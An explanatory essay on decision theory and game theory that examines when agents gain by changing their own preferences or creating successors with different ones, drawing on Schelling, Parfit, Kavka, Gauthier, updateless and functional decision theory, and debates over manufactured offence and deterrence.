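# Changing one's own preferences, or creating agents with new ones, to influence what others do: a problem for decision theory

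## Decision theories, commitments and the choice of one's own preferences

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and preferences. Game theory extends it to situations where the result depends on the choices of several agents. Work in both fields mostly takes the agents' preferences as fixed. But people respond to what they think others want, so an agent can sometimes do better by changing its own preferences or by creating another agent with different ones. For example, tenants tend to pay their rent on time when their landlord visibly enjoys lawsuits. Economists, philosophers and researchers on artificial agents have all studied versions of this strategy, and they disagree about when it helps and whether a rational agent needs it.

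In Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), a buyer wants a house that is worth $20,000 to him and hopes to pay $16,000. Announcing that he will go no higher does little to help if the seller knows he would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. Schelling, an economist, proposed that the buyer make the claim true. He could move his business out of the neighbourhood so that the house is worth only $16,000 to him, but then he gains nothing by buying it at that price. Or he could make an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, more than it is worth to him, so he would refuse. If the seller knows about the bet and prefers $16,000 to no sale, the seller will accept $16,000.

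Suppose that, instead of making the bet, the buyer could make himself resent paying more than $16,000 for this house so much that he would rather go without it. As with the bet, the seller must then accept at most $16,000 or lose the sale. Judged by his original preferences, the buyer is $4,000 better off, because by those preferences the house is worth as much as before. The scheme fails if the seller is angry enough to keep the house out of spite, which suggests that being spiteful would be useful to a seller.

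The Creator is the agent that changes itself or makes another agent, and the Successor is the agent that exists afterwards. The Counterparty is the other player, whose behaviour the Creator hopes to influence. A manufactured preference is one that the Creator takes on, or builds into another agent, for its effect on others. The Creator's preferences before the change determine whether the change was worthwhile.

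### Commitment and credibility

A utility function represents an agent's preferences by assigning each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. When chance is involved, the agent tries to maximize its expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of those numbers. The numbers need not match amounts of money or reflect sensible preferences, and the galled buyer has a utility function like anyone else.

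A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation it might observe. "Buy at $16,000 or less, refuse anything higher" is a policy. The price stays down because the buyer would refuse higher prices, even though the seller may never ask for them.

A commitment is a step that makes a later action certain or likely even if the agent would then prefer otherwise. It is credible when the Counterparty has good reason to expect the agent to follow through. The bet achieves this with a penalty. With a changed preference, the Successor *wants* to walk away when the time comes, and only the buyer's former self would have wished for something else. As Schelling pointed out, the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. A changed preference has the advantage that no third party can release the buyer from it.

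The drawback is that a preference is hard to show to others. Schelling argued that a commitment needlessly gives up flexibility unless the other side can see and understand it. Agents can also fake a preference, by signaling a taste for cooperation and then defecting. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) traces this weakness to the assumption that others can at least partly observe what an agent wants.

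### Three games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player cooperates or defects without knowing the other's choice. These payoffs come from Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014). The Creator's payoff is first in each pair.

| | Counterparty cooperates | Counterparty defects |
|---|---|---|
| Creator cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Creator defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives each player a higher payoff whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If the Creator merely comes to enjoy cooperating, the Counterparty still defects, and the Creator's payoff, measured by its old preferences, drops from 1 to 0.

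Players can do better if both change their preferences. In *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (Halpern, Heller and Winter, 2022), players can decide before the game to stop distinguishing between some payoffs. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 10 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 11 and the cooperator gets 0. If both players treat 10 and 11 as equally good, neither has a reason to defect on a cooperator. Neither can gain by returning to sharper preferences, because the partner would see the change and refuse any outcome that gives the deviator more than 10. The arrangement fails if players rarely observe each other's preferences.

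In the game of Chicken, two drivers are on a collision course. In Schelling's version, they are driving dynamite trucks on a road wide enough for only one. The numbers here are illustrative.

| | Counterparty yields | Counterparty goes on |
|---|---|---|
| Creator yields | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Creator goes on | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each driver wants to keep going if the other will yield, and to yield otherwise. If one driver would rather crash than yield, and the other can see this, the first gets the road unless the other has adopted the same preference.

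In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer offers a responder a split of a sum of money. The responder can accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing. For example, the sum might be $10, with two possible offers, each written with the proposer's payoff first.

| Offer to the responder | Responder accepts | Responder refuses |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| $1 | 9, 1 | 0, 0 |

A responder who cares only about money accepts $1, and a proposer who knows this offers $1. A responder who would find that offer insulting enough to refuse it gets $5.

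All three games mix shared and opposed interests, and manufactured preferences are useful only in such games. Halpern and colleagues argue that if one player's gain is always the other's loss, any commitment that helps the first player hurts the second, who does best to ignore it. If the players' interests coincide entirely, they can simply coordinate.

### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

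Refusing $1 costs a money-minded responder $1 at the moment of refusal. Whether a rational agent could refuse anyway, without changing its preferences, depends on what rational choice is. The usual test case is a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

In Newcomb's problem, as Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) present it in *Functional Decision Theory*, an agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor whose past predictions were right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B, and she has since left.

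Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act with the best causal consequences, given what it now knows. Box B is already full or empty. If p is the probability that it is full, taking it alone is worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so a CDT agent takes both whatever p is. But a predictor with 99% accuracy usually foresees this, so agents who take both boxes average $11,000, while those who take only box B average $990,000.

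Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that an agent should choose as if fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or someone predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of it to two calculators doing the same calculation on opposite sides of the globe. Neither causes the other's answer, but if both work, they give the same one. In Newcomb's problem, the FDT agent therefore takes one box, because it doesn't consider a case in which it takes both and a competent predictor expected it to take only one.

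Updateless decision theory (UDT) reaches the same verdict by having the agent follow the policy that looked best given its beliefs before the present observation. Wei Dai first described UDT in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), using a case called counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. If the coin lands heads, a CDT agent keeps its money, since paying now brings it nothing. A UDT agent pays because, with an accurate predictor, the policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average before the toss, and the policy of refusing was worth nothing.

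With x for the present observation, o for an outcome and u for the utility function, the contrast is this:

- CDT: choose the act *a* that maximises the sum over outcomes of P(o if I do *a*, given x) × u(o).
- UDT: choose the policy π that maximises the sum over outcomes of P(o if my procedure yields π) × u(o), then do what π prescribes for x.

The probabilities in the second rule are no longer conditioned on the observation x. The agent is "updateless" only in the sense that, when it ranks policies, it still considers the possibilities that its observation has excluded. It keeps its prior beliefs and its utility function, and it still uses the observation to look up what to do. It can also still learn, in effect. In Dai's example, someone draws balls one after another from an urn that starts with five red and five white, while the agent states the chance that the next is red. The best policy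 is to answer with the share of red among the remaining balls, as ordinary updating would. The two methods give different results when the agent's response to one observation affects what happens in cases where it would have observed something else, usually because somebody is predicting the agent.

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that also selects whole policies, so FDT and UDT agree in most of the cases that matter here. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* groups such views together as logical decision theories. They all need an account of what would follow if a fixed procedure gave an output that, as a matter of logic, it doesn't give, and nobody has a satisfactory general one.

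Critics of functional decision theory have a more basic objection, which concerns a variant of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, argues that taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though most people who choose rationally in this problem leave with only $1,000. On this view, the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor pays for a predicted act, whatever reasoning leads to it, and that an agent has some control over how it acts.

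Decision theories disagree less about what a Creator should do than they seem to, because CDT agents also see the value of becoming a different sort of agent, if they can do it in time. Soares and Fallenstein describe a CDT agent that is about to be copied and will then play the Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. Before the copying, it rewrites itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and each will get 2 instead of 1. If it misses that chance and gets another after the copying, it declines, because its choice no longer has any causal effect on the copy.

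A manufactured preference can have the same effect as a different decision theory. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver who is very good at detecting lies finds a traveller dying in the desert and will take her to town only if she is going to pay $1,000 on arrival. A CDT traveller knows that once in town she would have no reason to pay, so she cannot sincerely promise to, and the driver leaves her in the desert. An FDT traveller would pay, so she gets the ride. Arbital's version stipulates that the traveller attaches no value to keeping promises as such. The result depends on this stipulation, because a CDT traveller given a distaste for breaking her word that outweighs $1,000 would get the ride too.

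### The general form of the choice

A Creator with utility function u picks a Successor's utility function u′, from those it is able to produce, so as to maximise

**u(a(u′), r(u′))**

where a(u′) is what the Successor does and r(u′) is how the Counterparty responds. The u on the outside has no prime, because the Creator scores the result by its old preferences.

Suppose the response r is the same whatever u′ the Creator picks. An unchanged agent chooses the act that is best by u against r. A changed agent's act can be at most equally good by u, so the change cannot improve the result by u unless r depends on u′. The argument applies only when the unchanged agent is competent at getting what it wants and the new preference brings no other benefit. It does not cover, for example, a person who makes himself like exercise to overcome his laziness.

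Dependence is necessary but not enough. Write a and r for what happens without the change, and a′ and r′ for what happens with it. The Creator's gain then splits into two parts:

[u(a′, r) − u(a, r)] + [u(a′, r′) − u(a′, r)]

The first bracket is the direct effect, the loss from acting on the wrong preferences while the Counterparty's response stays the same. This effect is never positive if a was the best reply to r. The second bracket is the indirect effect of the Counterparty's new response. Suppose, for example, that without the change the buyer would have paid $19,000, the driver would have yielded to a truck that kept going, and the responder would have accepted $1.

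| Creator | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| House buyer who won't pay over $16,000 | −$1,000 | +$4,000 | +$3,000 |
| Prisoner who likes cooperating | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Driver who would rather crash than yield | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| Responder who refuses $1 | −$1 | +$5 | +$4 |

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) proved in *What to maximize if you must* that in almost every game where players choose from a continuous range of options, such as prices or quantities, and for almost every kind of bias, some amount of the bias benefits the player who has it. A slightly biased player moves only slightly away from the best act, where the payoff curve is flat, so the direct loss is negligible, but the effect of the rival's reaction generally isn't. The bias must be in the right direction, because in a game where a little altruism helps, a little spite usually hurts. The main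 proof assumes that rivals observe the bias perfectly.

The Creator's decision theory determines which responses count in r. A CDT Creator counts only the responses that its choice of u′ will cause. A UDT Creator also counts the responses of those who predicted that choice. It may have less need for a new preference, since Yudkowsky and Soares claim that such agents can act as they would have committed themselves to act, without making the commitment. This helps only if the Counterparty can tell which policy the agent follows. If the Counterparty can read the agent's preferences but not its policy, the agent still has a reason to change its preferences.

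### Changing oneself and making another agent

The formula is the same whether the Successor is the Creator's later self or a separate agent. Heifetz and colleagues also draw this parallel, noting that their result implies that a player can gain by hiring a delegate with different preferences. The distinction between a later self and a separate agent matters mainly when the Counterparty doesn't respond as hoped.

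Suppose the seller will not go below $17,000. The buyer who changed his own preferences is content to walk away, because he no longer has the preferences by which doing so loses him $3,000. A buyer who sent an agent instead still wants the house at $17,000 and would like to call the agent with new instructions. If the seller knows that he can, the agent's firmness will have little influence. This is why Schelling was interested in messengers too far away to recall and in boards of directors that cannot meet again for months. He also noted that an agent may have its own incentives. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the driver it insures, because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents.

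Creating an agent with new preferences can be easier to show to others than changing one's own. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models people who choose between an AI that must act morally and one without that constraint. Others can see the choice, and the AI then carries it out, so a user cannot appear committed while keeping the option to defect.

But a Creator who survives alongside its Successor can regret having made it and be obstructed by it. In Schelling's example, union officials stir up their members before wage talks so that management, which is offering $1.60, will believe the officials couldn't accept less than $2 even if they wanted to. If management still refuses to pay $2, the officials face a strike that they caused and can no longer prevent.

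## Creating an agent that opposes its creator's own action

Schelling's union officials never wanted the strike they made possible, but other Creators deliberately arrange to be obstructed because they expect to want the wrong things later. The best-known example is in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He also asks her to promise that she will refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should regard the man who asks as only his "corrupted later self". Years later, after he has inherited the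 land and his ideals have faded, he asks for her consent and she refuses.

The Creator is the young man, and the Counterparty is the same man in middle age. The Successor is his wife in her new role as guardian. He gave her a preference about the land that she may not have had before, although he did not create her. He chose that preference for its effect on the man he might become. By the young man's preferences, the arrangement is worthwhile if his older self would otherwise have kept the land and if his wife holds firm.

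### Why her refusal binds him

The document gives her a veto, and her promise determines how she will use it. Without the promise, she might decide in middle age that she too would enjoy a large income, and let him keep the land. If she had made the promise but had no veto, she could reproach him but not stop him from keeping the land.

The veto works whatever decision theory the older man follows, because he still needs his wife's signature. How she makes decisions matters more. When he asks her to sign, refusing brings her no benefit and causes considerable conflict at home. A wife who kept promises only when doing so had good consequences for her might well give in, and a young man who foresaw this would have gained nothing by asking for her promise. He needs a wife who minds breaking her word, a trait that would also have saved the CDT traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker.

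The promise is worded too broadly. It requires her to refuse if he ever changes his mind, but he asked for it only because he might lose his ideals. Suppose that at forty-five he is still a socialist, and learns that under a new law the document will deliver the land to the local moneylender. He wants to revoke it and reach the peasants by another route. Taken literally, her promise requires her to refuse, even though its purpose requires her to agree. A good guardian would hold the young man's values fixed and still listen to evidence. But a man who has simply grown fond of his estate also has a strong motive to claim that he has found such evidence.

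### Whether he may release her

Ordinarily, the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. Parfit thinks the older man cannot. He thinks that what matters in survival is the psychological connections of memory, intention and character, and the overlapping chains they form over time. These connections come in degrees. In one of Parfit's imaginary cases, he always votes Socialist and fuses with a stranger who always votes Conservative, and the resulting person is a floating voter. Where the connections between a man's youth and his middle age are weak enough, Parfit is willing to speak of an earlier and a later self, and he takes promises to hold between selves. On this view, the wife cannot be released from her promise because the self she made it to no longer exists.

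Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, accepts this view of promising for the sake of argument and argues that it undermines the example. If a later self cannot release someone from a promise made to an earlier self, by the same reasoning an earlier self cannot bind a later one. Yet the young man signs away land that only his later self will inherit. One could reply that giving something away differs from promising on another's behalf, and that a father who gambles away the family estate leaves his son poorer without binding him to anything. But the father owned the estate when he lost it, whereas the young man does not yet own the land he signs away.

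Beck also points out that wives change. About twenty years have passed, and Parfit admits that he remembers very little of his own life twenty years before he wrote the book. If the husband has become a new self in that time, the wife probably has too, and her younger self's promise doesn't bind her. If each has changed only partially, she keeps some of her obligation, but he keeps some of his right to release her. She made the promise to her young husband as a whole, not only to the socialist in him, and he has lost his socialism but kept most of his memories, traits and projects.

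The view also has an odd consequence for marriage, which likewise rests on a promise and ends when a spouse dies. Beck argues that if the young man's self has died, the woman is his widow rather than the wife whose consent the document requires. Parfit could repair this by having people marry someone "and all their future selves", but no wording would let the person making a vow bind her own later selves. The young Russian might be content without the repair, because if the older man has no wife, nobody can revoke the document until he marries again.

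The older man can be defended too. In *Saving Machines From Themselves*, Suber (2002) considers machines that can rewrite their own code, and describes "desire surfing". A machine alters itself to get A but ends up wanting B, then alters itself to get B but ends up wanting C, until it has become something it would once have found abhorrent. Suber thinks that doing this to someone else would be a horrible imposition, but that if the machine consented at each step, much of the ground for condemning the result disappears. He notes that many sane adults have become people their younger selves would have deplored, and conclude that the young don't know what is worth wanting. He makes an exception where the new desires harm others without their consent. The young man and the older one would disagree about whether a landlord who keeps his land harms the peasants who would otherwise have received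 it.

Parfit's claim that the older man has no power of release is therefore too strong. He is still in large part the man who asked for the promise, so his request should count for something. But she promised with exactly this request in mind, and the promise would be useless if she gave way whenever he sincerely wanted her to.

### Power and consideration

Suppose the law changes so that the older man can revoke the document without his wife's consent, but she still objects. Her objection might give him a reason to refrain because she can punish him, for instance by leaving, or because he cares about her and doesn't want to make her unhappy.

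A wife's threat to leave can influence even a husband who cares only about himself, but he has to believe that she would really leave, which is the usual difficulty with retaliation. If she would only grieve, she doesn't need to plan any action, but he has to believe that her grief would be genuine, and he has to care about it. If he doesn't care, he will revoke the document, and she will be worse off than if she had never cared about the land.

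If he could revoke the document without her ever finding out, neither fear of her leaving nor concern for her feelings would stop him. He would still have a reason to refrain if he cared about her wishes themselves, including those he could thwart in secret. A Creator who plans to rely on the kindness of others should therefore know whether they care about wishes themselves or only about feelings. Making oneself suffer at the sight of something deters considerate people from doing it openly, but those who care only about feelings may still do it in secret.

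### Updateless reasoning when values change

Even if the older man has full power over the land and no concern for his wife, he might still have a reason to let the gift stand if his decision theory supplied one. UDT need not supply one, although its reliance on earlier beliefs seems to suggest that he must side with his younger self. UDT ranks policies using a set of beliefs and a utility function, and only the beliefs have to be the earlier ones. If he uses his current utility function, he chooses the policy that he would have expected, at twenty-five, to best satisfy his preferences at forty-five, which is to keep the land.

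Early work on UDT mostly avoided the problem by assuming that an agent's preferences stay the same. On that assumption, the older man's taste for landowning is a malfunction, and he should go on serving the peasants. The assumption suits an artificial agent whose designer permanently fixes its utility function, but it doesn't give a man who has stopped caring about the peasants, and who doesn't feel that anything is wrong with him, a reason to keep serving them.

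UDT can bind him in another way if his younger self is good at predicting him. Suppose the young man can sign one of two documents. One gives everything to the peasants irrevocably. The other, which the older man can revoke, leaves the older man a country house, worth 10 to him, and gives away the rest, worth 90 to him. The young man would like his older self to have a home, so he signs the revocable document if he expects his older self to honour it, and otherwise signs the irrevocable one.

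| Older self's policy | What the young man signs | Older self gets |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke if possible | Irrevocable document | 0 |
| Honour the gift | Revocable document | 10 |

A CDT landlord holding the revocable document would revoke it and keep 100, so a young man who foresees this won't sign a revocable document. A UDT landlord honours the gift, even though he doesn't care about the peasants, and gets the house. This is Parfit's hitchhiker again, except that the driver and the traveller are the same man at different ages. The arrangement fails if the young man only hopes that the landlord will honour the gift, rather than predicting what he will do, because then the landlord's policy has no effect on what the young man signs.

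The AI researcher Richard Ngo has questioned why UDT should go back to earlier beliefs but keep present values. In the version he discusses, the agent imagines an earlier reasoner choosing its policy. That reasoner has less information and less time to think than the present agent, but the same utility function. Ngo finds this suspicious. He asks how the agent can know what it cares about if it goes back so far that it doesn't know who or where it is.

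He first considered having the earlier reasoner choose a policy that covers every utility function it might come to have. But the reasoner would then have to add the satisfactions of a possible socialist to those of a possible landlord, and there is no standard way to do that. Next he tried having it choose both a policy and a procedure for working out its values from experience. He dropped this version because an agent that judges such a procedure by the values the procedure produces can do very well by becoming easy to please. He eventually suggested that the agent return to its earlier preferences as well as its earlier beliefs, and use those preferences, including any about how its values should develop, to choose both the policy and the procedure.

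Under this proposal, the older Russian's duty depends on what he once thought about growing older. Parfit's young man thought that losing his ideals would be a corruption, so the older man must honour the gift. If the young man had instead expected experience to make him wiser, he would have endorsed his older self's judgement in advance, and the older man could keep the estate with a clear conscience. The proposal must also specify the age from which his views count, since at ten he may have wanted to be a cavalry officer. Ngo remarked that the change would bring UDT closer to an ethical theory, and he became more doubtful about the whole idea of returning to an earlier agent and letting it make commitments.

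Ngo also suggested thinking of a commitment as a part of the agent that still votes on what to do but no longer learns. The harm it does depends on how often it votes foolishly. The young Russian gave his wife roughly this role, and Beck's point about her ageing is that a living person is poorly suited to it.

### Manufactured offence

The wife came to care about the land because someone asked her to. People can also come to mind things more without being asked, and considerate people will then avoid doing those things. Suppose that an act of yours benefits you by 10 and harms an objector by 4. You give his interests the same weight as your own, so you go ahead, for a total gain of 6. Now suppose the objector comes to mind the act more, so that it would harm him by 15. Going ahead would produce a total loss of 5, so you abstain. By changing, the objector has avoided the original harm of 4,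 while you have lost a benefit of 10.

Scott Alexander's essay *Offense versus harm minimization* (2011) set off a long argument about such cases. Alexander imagined that an alien prankster had tampered with the brains of the British so that pictures of salmon caused them psychic pain. The British politely ask others to stop photographing salmon, and most people would feel some obligation to stop. Alexander compared this with the distress that drawings of Muhammad cause many Muslims, and argued that people should usually stop in such cases too.

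Many readers objected that he had built the example to leave strategy out, since the British didn't choose their sensitivity and gain nothing by it. The commenter jtk3 changed the story so that the British put the electrodes in their own brains and made a tradition of shocking themselves whenever others published drawings of King Arthur. jtk3 thought people would have much less sympathy for the British in this version, and that it was closer to the real dispute. Another reader argued that anyone who simply adds up harms is exceptionally easy to exploit, because others can get what they want by learning to care tremendously about it.

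Alexander doubted that people could do this, or would want to. He asked why anyone would take a pill to make something unbearable if it didn't already bother them. In the illustration, the objector has a motive because the act already leaves him 4 worse off. People may also want to stop an act for reasons other than distress, such as protecting the standing of a group they belong to. On this account, incentives also shape people's feelings without any decision on their part. A child whose tantrums succeed will have more of them, without pretending to be upset, so strategic distress can also be sincere. Alexander eventually conceded that he was confused, and that his arguments for usually giving way no longer persuaded him.

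Deliberately changing one's preferences has its own drawbacks. In *Algorithm-dependent problems with self-modification*, a mother who can tell when her child is lying offers to pay for lunch if the child acquires a real revulsion to eating animals. The child concludes that being able to keep eating meat is worth more than a free lunch, and declines. The post adds that people can have preferences about their own preferences. Its author would not want to want to kill people, even with a guarantee of never acting on it. Someone who dislikes the idea of being touchy has a similar reason not to become touchy, whatever the benefits.

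The objector also takes a risk, since you might go ahead anyway. He judges the outcome by his old preferences, but pain was bad by those too. If the new sensitivity makes the act cause him 15 units of real suffering, the change is worth making only if he is more than 73% confident that you will abstain. He can lower that threshold to a little over 60% by choosing a sensitivity just over 10, which is still enough to stop you.

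Taken far enough, the strategy produces a utility monster, which Nozick invented as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total well-being. *Humans are utility monsters* defines the monster as capable of more pleasure than everyone else combined, so a utilitarian has to sacrifice everyone else to it. Most people find this repugnant, though the post suggests that they may feel differently if the monster's capacity comes from a more highly developed brain. Barta (2024), in *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, sorts the monsters into types and concludes that some are probably acceptable, while others are monstrous for reasons that may differ from Nozick's. A utilitarian can consistently accept a monster that was born with its capacity for pleasure but resist one that became a monster because utilitarians were present.

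### Counting all harm, or discounting some of it

You could resist by adopting a policy of ignoring any harm that someone took on to influence you. You would still count the objector's original loss of 4 from the act. This table continues the illustration, with your payoff listed first.

| The objector's sensitivity | You count all felt harm | You discount harm adopted for effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 4 | You act: 10, −4 | You act: 10, −4 |
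| Raised from 4 to 15 | You abstain: 0, 0 | You act: 10, −15 |
| Always 15 | You abstain: 0, 0 | You abstain: 0, 0 |

If you count everything, the objector does better by raising his sensitivity, and the total falls from 6 to 0. If you discount, raising it turns a loss of 4 into a loss of 15. An objector who knows that you discount therefore doesn't raise his sensitivity, and the loss of 15 never occurs.

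The policy is hard to follow if the objector has changed anyway. By then, going ahead with the action does more harm than good, and a considerate CDT agent abstains because its choice cannot undo the change. An objector who expects this will change. A UDT agent whose policy the objector can predict still applies the discount, for the same reason that it pays in counterfactual mugging.

If you give the adopted harm any weight, however small, the objector can still stop you by making himself sensitive enough to your action. He needs a total sensitivity of just over 16 if you count the adopted harm at half weight, and just over 64 if you count it at a tenth. But the gamble gets worse for him as his sensitivity rises, and at 64 he would have to be about 94% sure that you would back down.

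All this assumes that you can tell which sensitivities people adopted to influence others, a difficulty that also arises with threats. Alexander's readers proposed some tests. One was that natural offence ends when people get what they asked for, while strategic offence leads to further demands. But someone who politely asked for less than he wanted will also ask for more. Another commenter observed that the British would regard their reaction to salmon as a defect, presumably one they would be glad to lose, whereas the people jtk3 had in mind regard theirs as healthy and justified. But that test would wrongly classify anyone's serious convictions as strategic, including those of the young Russian, who would have refused any treatment that removed his socialism.

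If you cannot tell which objectors were always this sensitive, you might ignore the objections and always act. Suppose a share *s* of objectors have always been disposed to suffer a harm of 15, while the rest would suffer 4 but would raise it to 15 if that benefited them. If you count all felt harm, everyone turns up at 15, so you never act and the average result is 0. Always acting yields an average of 6 − 11*s*, which is better if *s* is below about 55%. Even then, it is unjust to the naturally sensitive, who suffer 15 each because of what other people would have done.

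The law could focus on the act that caused the feeling rather than on the feeling's strength. In *Rethinking the Offense Principle*, Simester and von Hirsch consider whether the criminal law should punish offensive conduct only if it is also wrong and leads to harm. Requiring a wrong would remove most of the incentive to create offence deliberately, because hating an act more doesn't make it wrong. It would also leave the British without a remedy, unless photographing salmon is wrong because it causes them pain. In that case, the strength of the feeling would matter again.

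The most serious objection to discounting is that the harm is real, whatever its origin. One of Suber's machines operates on itself to cure its migraines, botches the surgery, and ends up cultivating them, though it still finds them insufferably painful. Nobody would think the pain hurt less because the machine had caused it. Many people with a cultivated sensitivity also had no part in creating it, because they grew up with a taboo that earlier generations found useful. One of Alexander's readers remarked that someone raised to regard a thing as the ultimate taboo can't simply decide not to mind it.

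Parfit's view of persons makes this objection harder to answer. If a deep enough change of values produces a new self, the person who feels the 15 is not the person who arranged to feel it. Discounting his pain punishes him for a decision made by someone who no longer exists. The policy can still deter Creators who care what happens to their Successors, but the Successor suffers whenever deterrence fails.

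A gentler policy would be to abstain from the act but give less weight to the objector's other wishes, so that he loses more elsewhere than the 4 he avoids by becoming more sensitive. Nobody then suffers the harm of 15, and an objector who foresees the policy has no reason to change. The policy works on people who want things from you, but it hardly affects someone who only wants you to keep your distance.

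## Deterrence: giving oneself a preference for retaliation

The objector who makes himself more sensitive relies on other people caring about how he feels. An enemy who would happily see him suffer doesn't care, so a Creator facing such an enemy may do better to acquire a preference for retaliation. But retaliating often does the victim no good once the harm has happened, and the enemy may know this.

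Philosophers usually discuss this deterrence dilemma as a stand-off between two nuclear powers. Suppose the defender values not being attacked at 0, an unanswered attack at −10, and an attack followed by retaliation at −15, because retaliating kills many more people and saves nobody. Suppose also that the enemy can tell whether the defender would retaliate.

| Defender's disposition | Chance of attack | Result of an attack | Expected value |
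|---|---|---|---|
| Won't retaliate | 0.5 | −10 | −5 |
| Will retaliate | 0.1 | −15 | −1.5 |

The disposition to retaliate raises the defender's expected value by 3.5. It lowers the chance of losing 10 in an attack from 50% to 10%, but adds a 10% chance of losing a further 5 by retaliating. Once the missiles have landed, retaliating achieves nothing and loses the defender that further 5. The disposition deters the enemy only if the enemy knows about it. If the enemy never found out and still attacked half the time, the defender's expected value would fall to −7.5.

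The dilemma arises only if easier methods of deterrence fail. The philosopher David Lewis lists several in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984). The defender might bluff, make retaliation automatic, seem prone to uncontrolled rage, or leave the enemy guessing. It might also stake its reputation on retaliating, so that retaliation would serve some purpose. Lewis thought the remaining puzzle was fun for philosophers but had nothing to do with the nuclear deterrence his own country practised.

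### An intention that it would be wrong to carry out

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation that expects spies or leaks to expose any bluff, so it must really intend to retaliate, knowing that retaliation would kill millions of innocent civilians. His question is mainly about morality. He assumes that when the stakes are this high, one should do whatever has the best expected results, which here means forming the intention. It can therefore be right to form an intention that would be wrong to carry out.

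This contradicts the principle that intending to do wrong is itself wrong, which Aquinas, Kant and Bentham all seem to have accepted. Kavka's explanation is that an intention normally matters only because of the act it leads to, so people judge the intention by the act. But a deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and if it works, the act never happens.

He then argued that a rational and good defender cannot form the intention to retaliate. Such a defender knows that after an attack it would have conclusive reasons not to do so, and pledging to retaliate doesn't change those reasons.

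Kavka's toxin puzzle raises the same difficulty in a case that doesn't involve retaliation. A wealthy scholar will put $1 million in your account at midnight if he believes you sincerely intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you miserably ill for a day, and the scholar is very good at reading intentions. By morning, you either have the money or you don't, and drinking can only make you ill. If you know at midnight that you will have no reason to drink, it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to.

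The defender must therefore either hand over control of the retaliation or come to prefer retaliating. Strategists had already recommended giving control to people known to be vengeful, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. Kavka added that the defender could change its own preferences. It could start a process, such as a programme of re-education, that it hopes will leave it caring more about retribution than about innocent lives. Kavka compares this to a lazy student who enrols at a good college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits. He calls changing oneself in the defender's way self-corruption, and concludes that it can be morally right.

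One might reply that a good person would be better at bluffing than at becoming wicked. Kavka answers that the defender can do both, bluffing while it works on its character. He adds that a nation already corrupt enough to mean its threats might do wrong by reforming. He also observes that people suspect that someone who refuses to corrupt himself, and lets the disaster happen, cares too much about his own purity. If someone succeeds in corrupting himself, they wonder how good he was to begin with. They most admire the person who sincerely tries to corrupt himself and fails.

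### Making oneself irrational

Parfit considers a more drastic change in a case he calls "Schelling's answer to armed robbery", which the blog post *Rational Irrationality* (2005) summarises. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he hands over the gold in his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him entirely irrational. He tells the robber that he loves his children and therefore wants them killed. When the robber tortures him, he cries out in agony and asks the robber to go on. The robber now has no way to make him open the safe. Taking the drug was rational, although what the man does under its influence is not.

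The drug has to do more than give the man new preferences. If it only made him want his children dead, a robber who realised this could threaten to spare them. The gold is safe because threats no longer reliably affect what he does, though he might also open the safe for no reason. To deter others, by contrast, a retaliator has to be predictable.

Parfit (2001) takes the same view of dispositions in general, arguing that one can have good reason to acquire a disposition and still be irrational to act on it. He is responding to the philosopher David Gauthier, who held that if a disposition is in our interests, it is rational to act on it. One of Parfit's objections is that different dispositions can be in our interests at different times. A disposition to retaliate is useful the day before an attack and harmful the day after, so Gauthier has to say which day determines whether retaliating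 is rational.

### Gauthier's two answers

In a 1984 paper, Gauthier argued that if it is rational to form the intention to retaliate, it is rational to carry it out. He thought nobody could consistently accept a deterrent policy and reject the actions it requires. Lewis saw no inconsistency, because forming the intention and later retaliating are different actions, and he could approve of the first and condemn the second.

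Gauthier was unhappy with any theory on which being rational makes it harder to get what one wants. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he says he would drink the toxin. Most people would agree to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube set to release the toxin into their mouths at eight, if that were the only way to convince the scholar. Simply deciding to drink is better, since it earns the same million without the night on the couch. Gauthier concludes that we should judge a way of deliberating by all its effects, including the opportunities it opens up.

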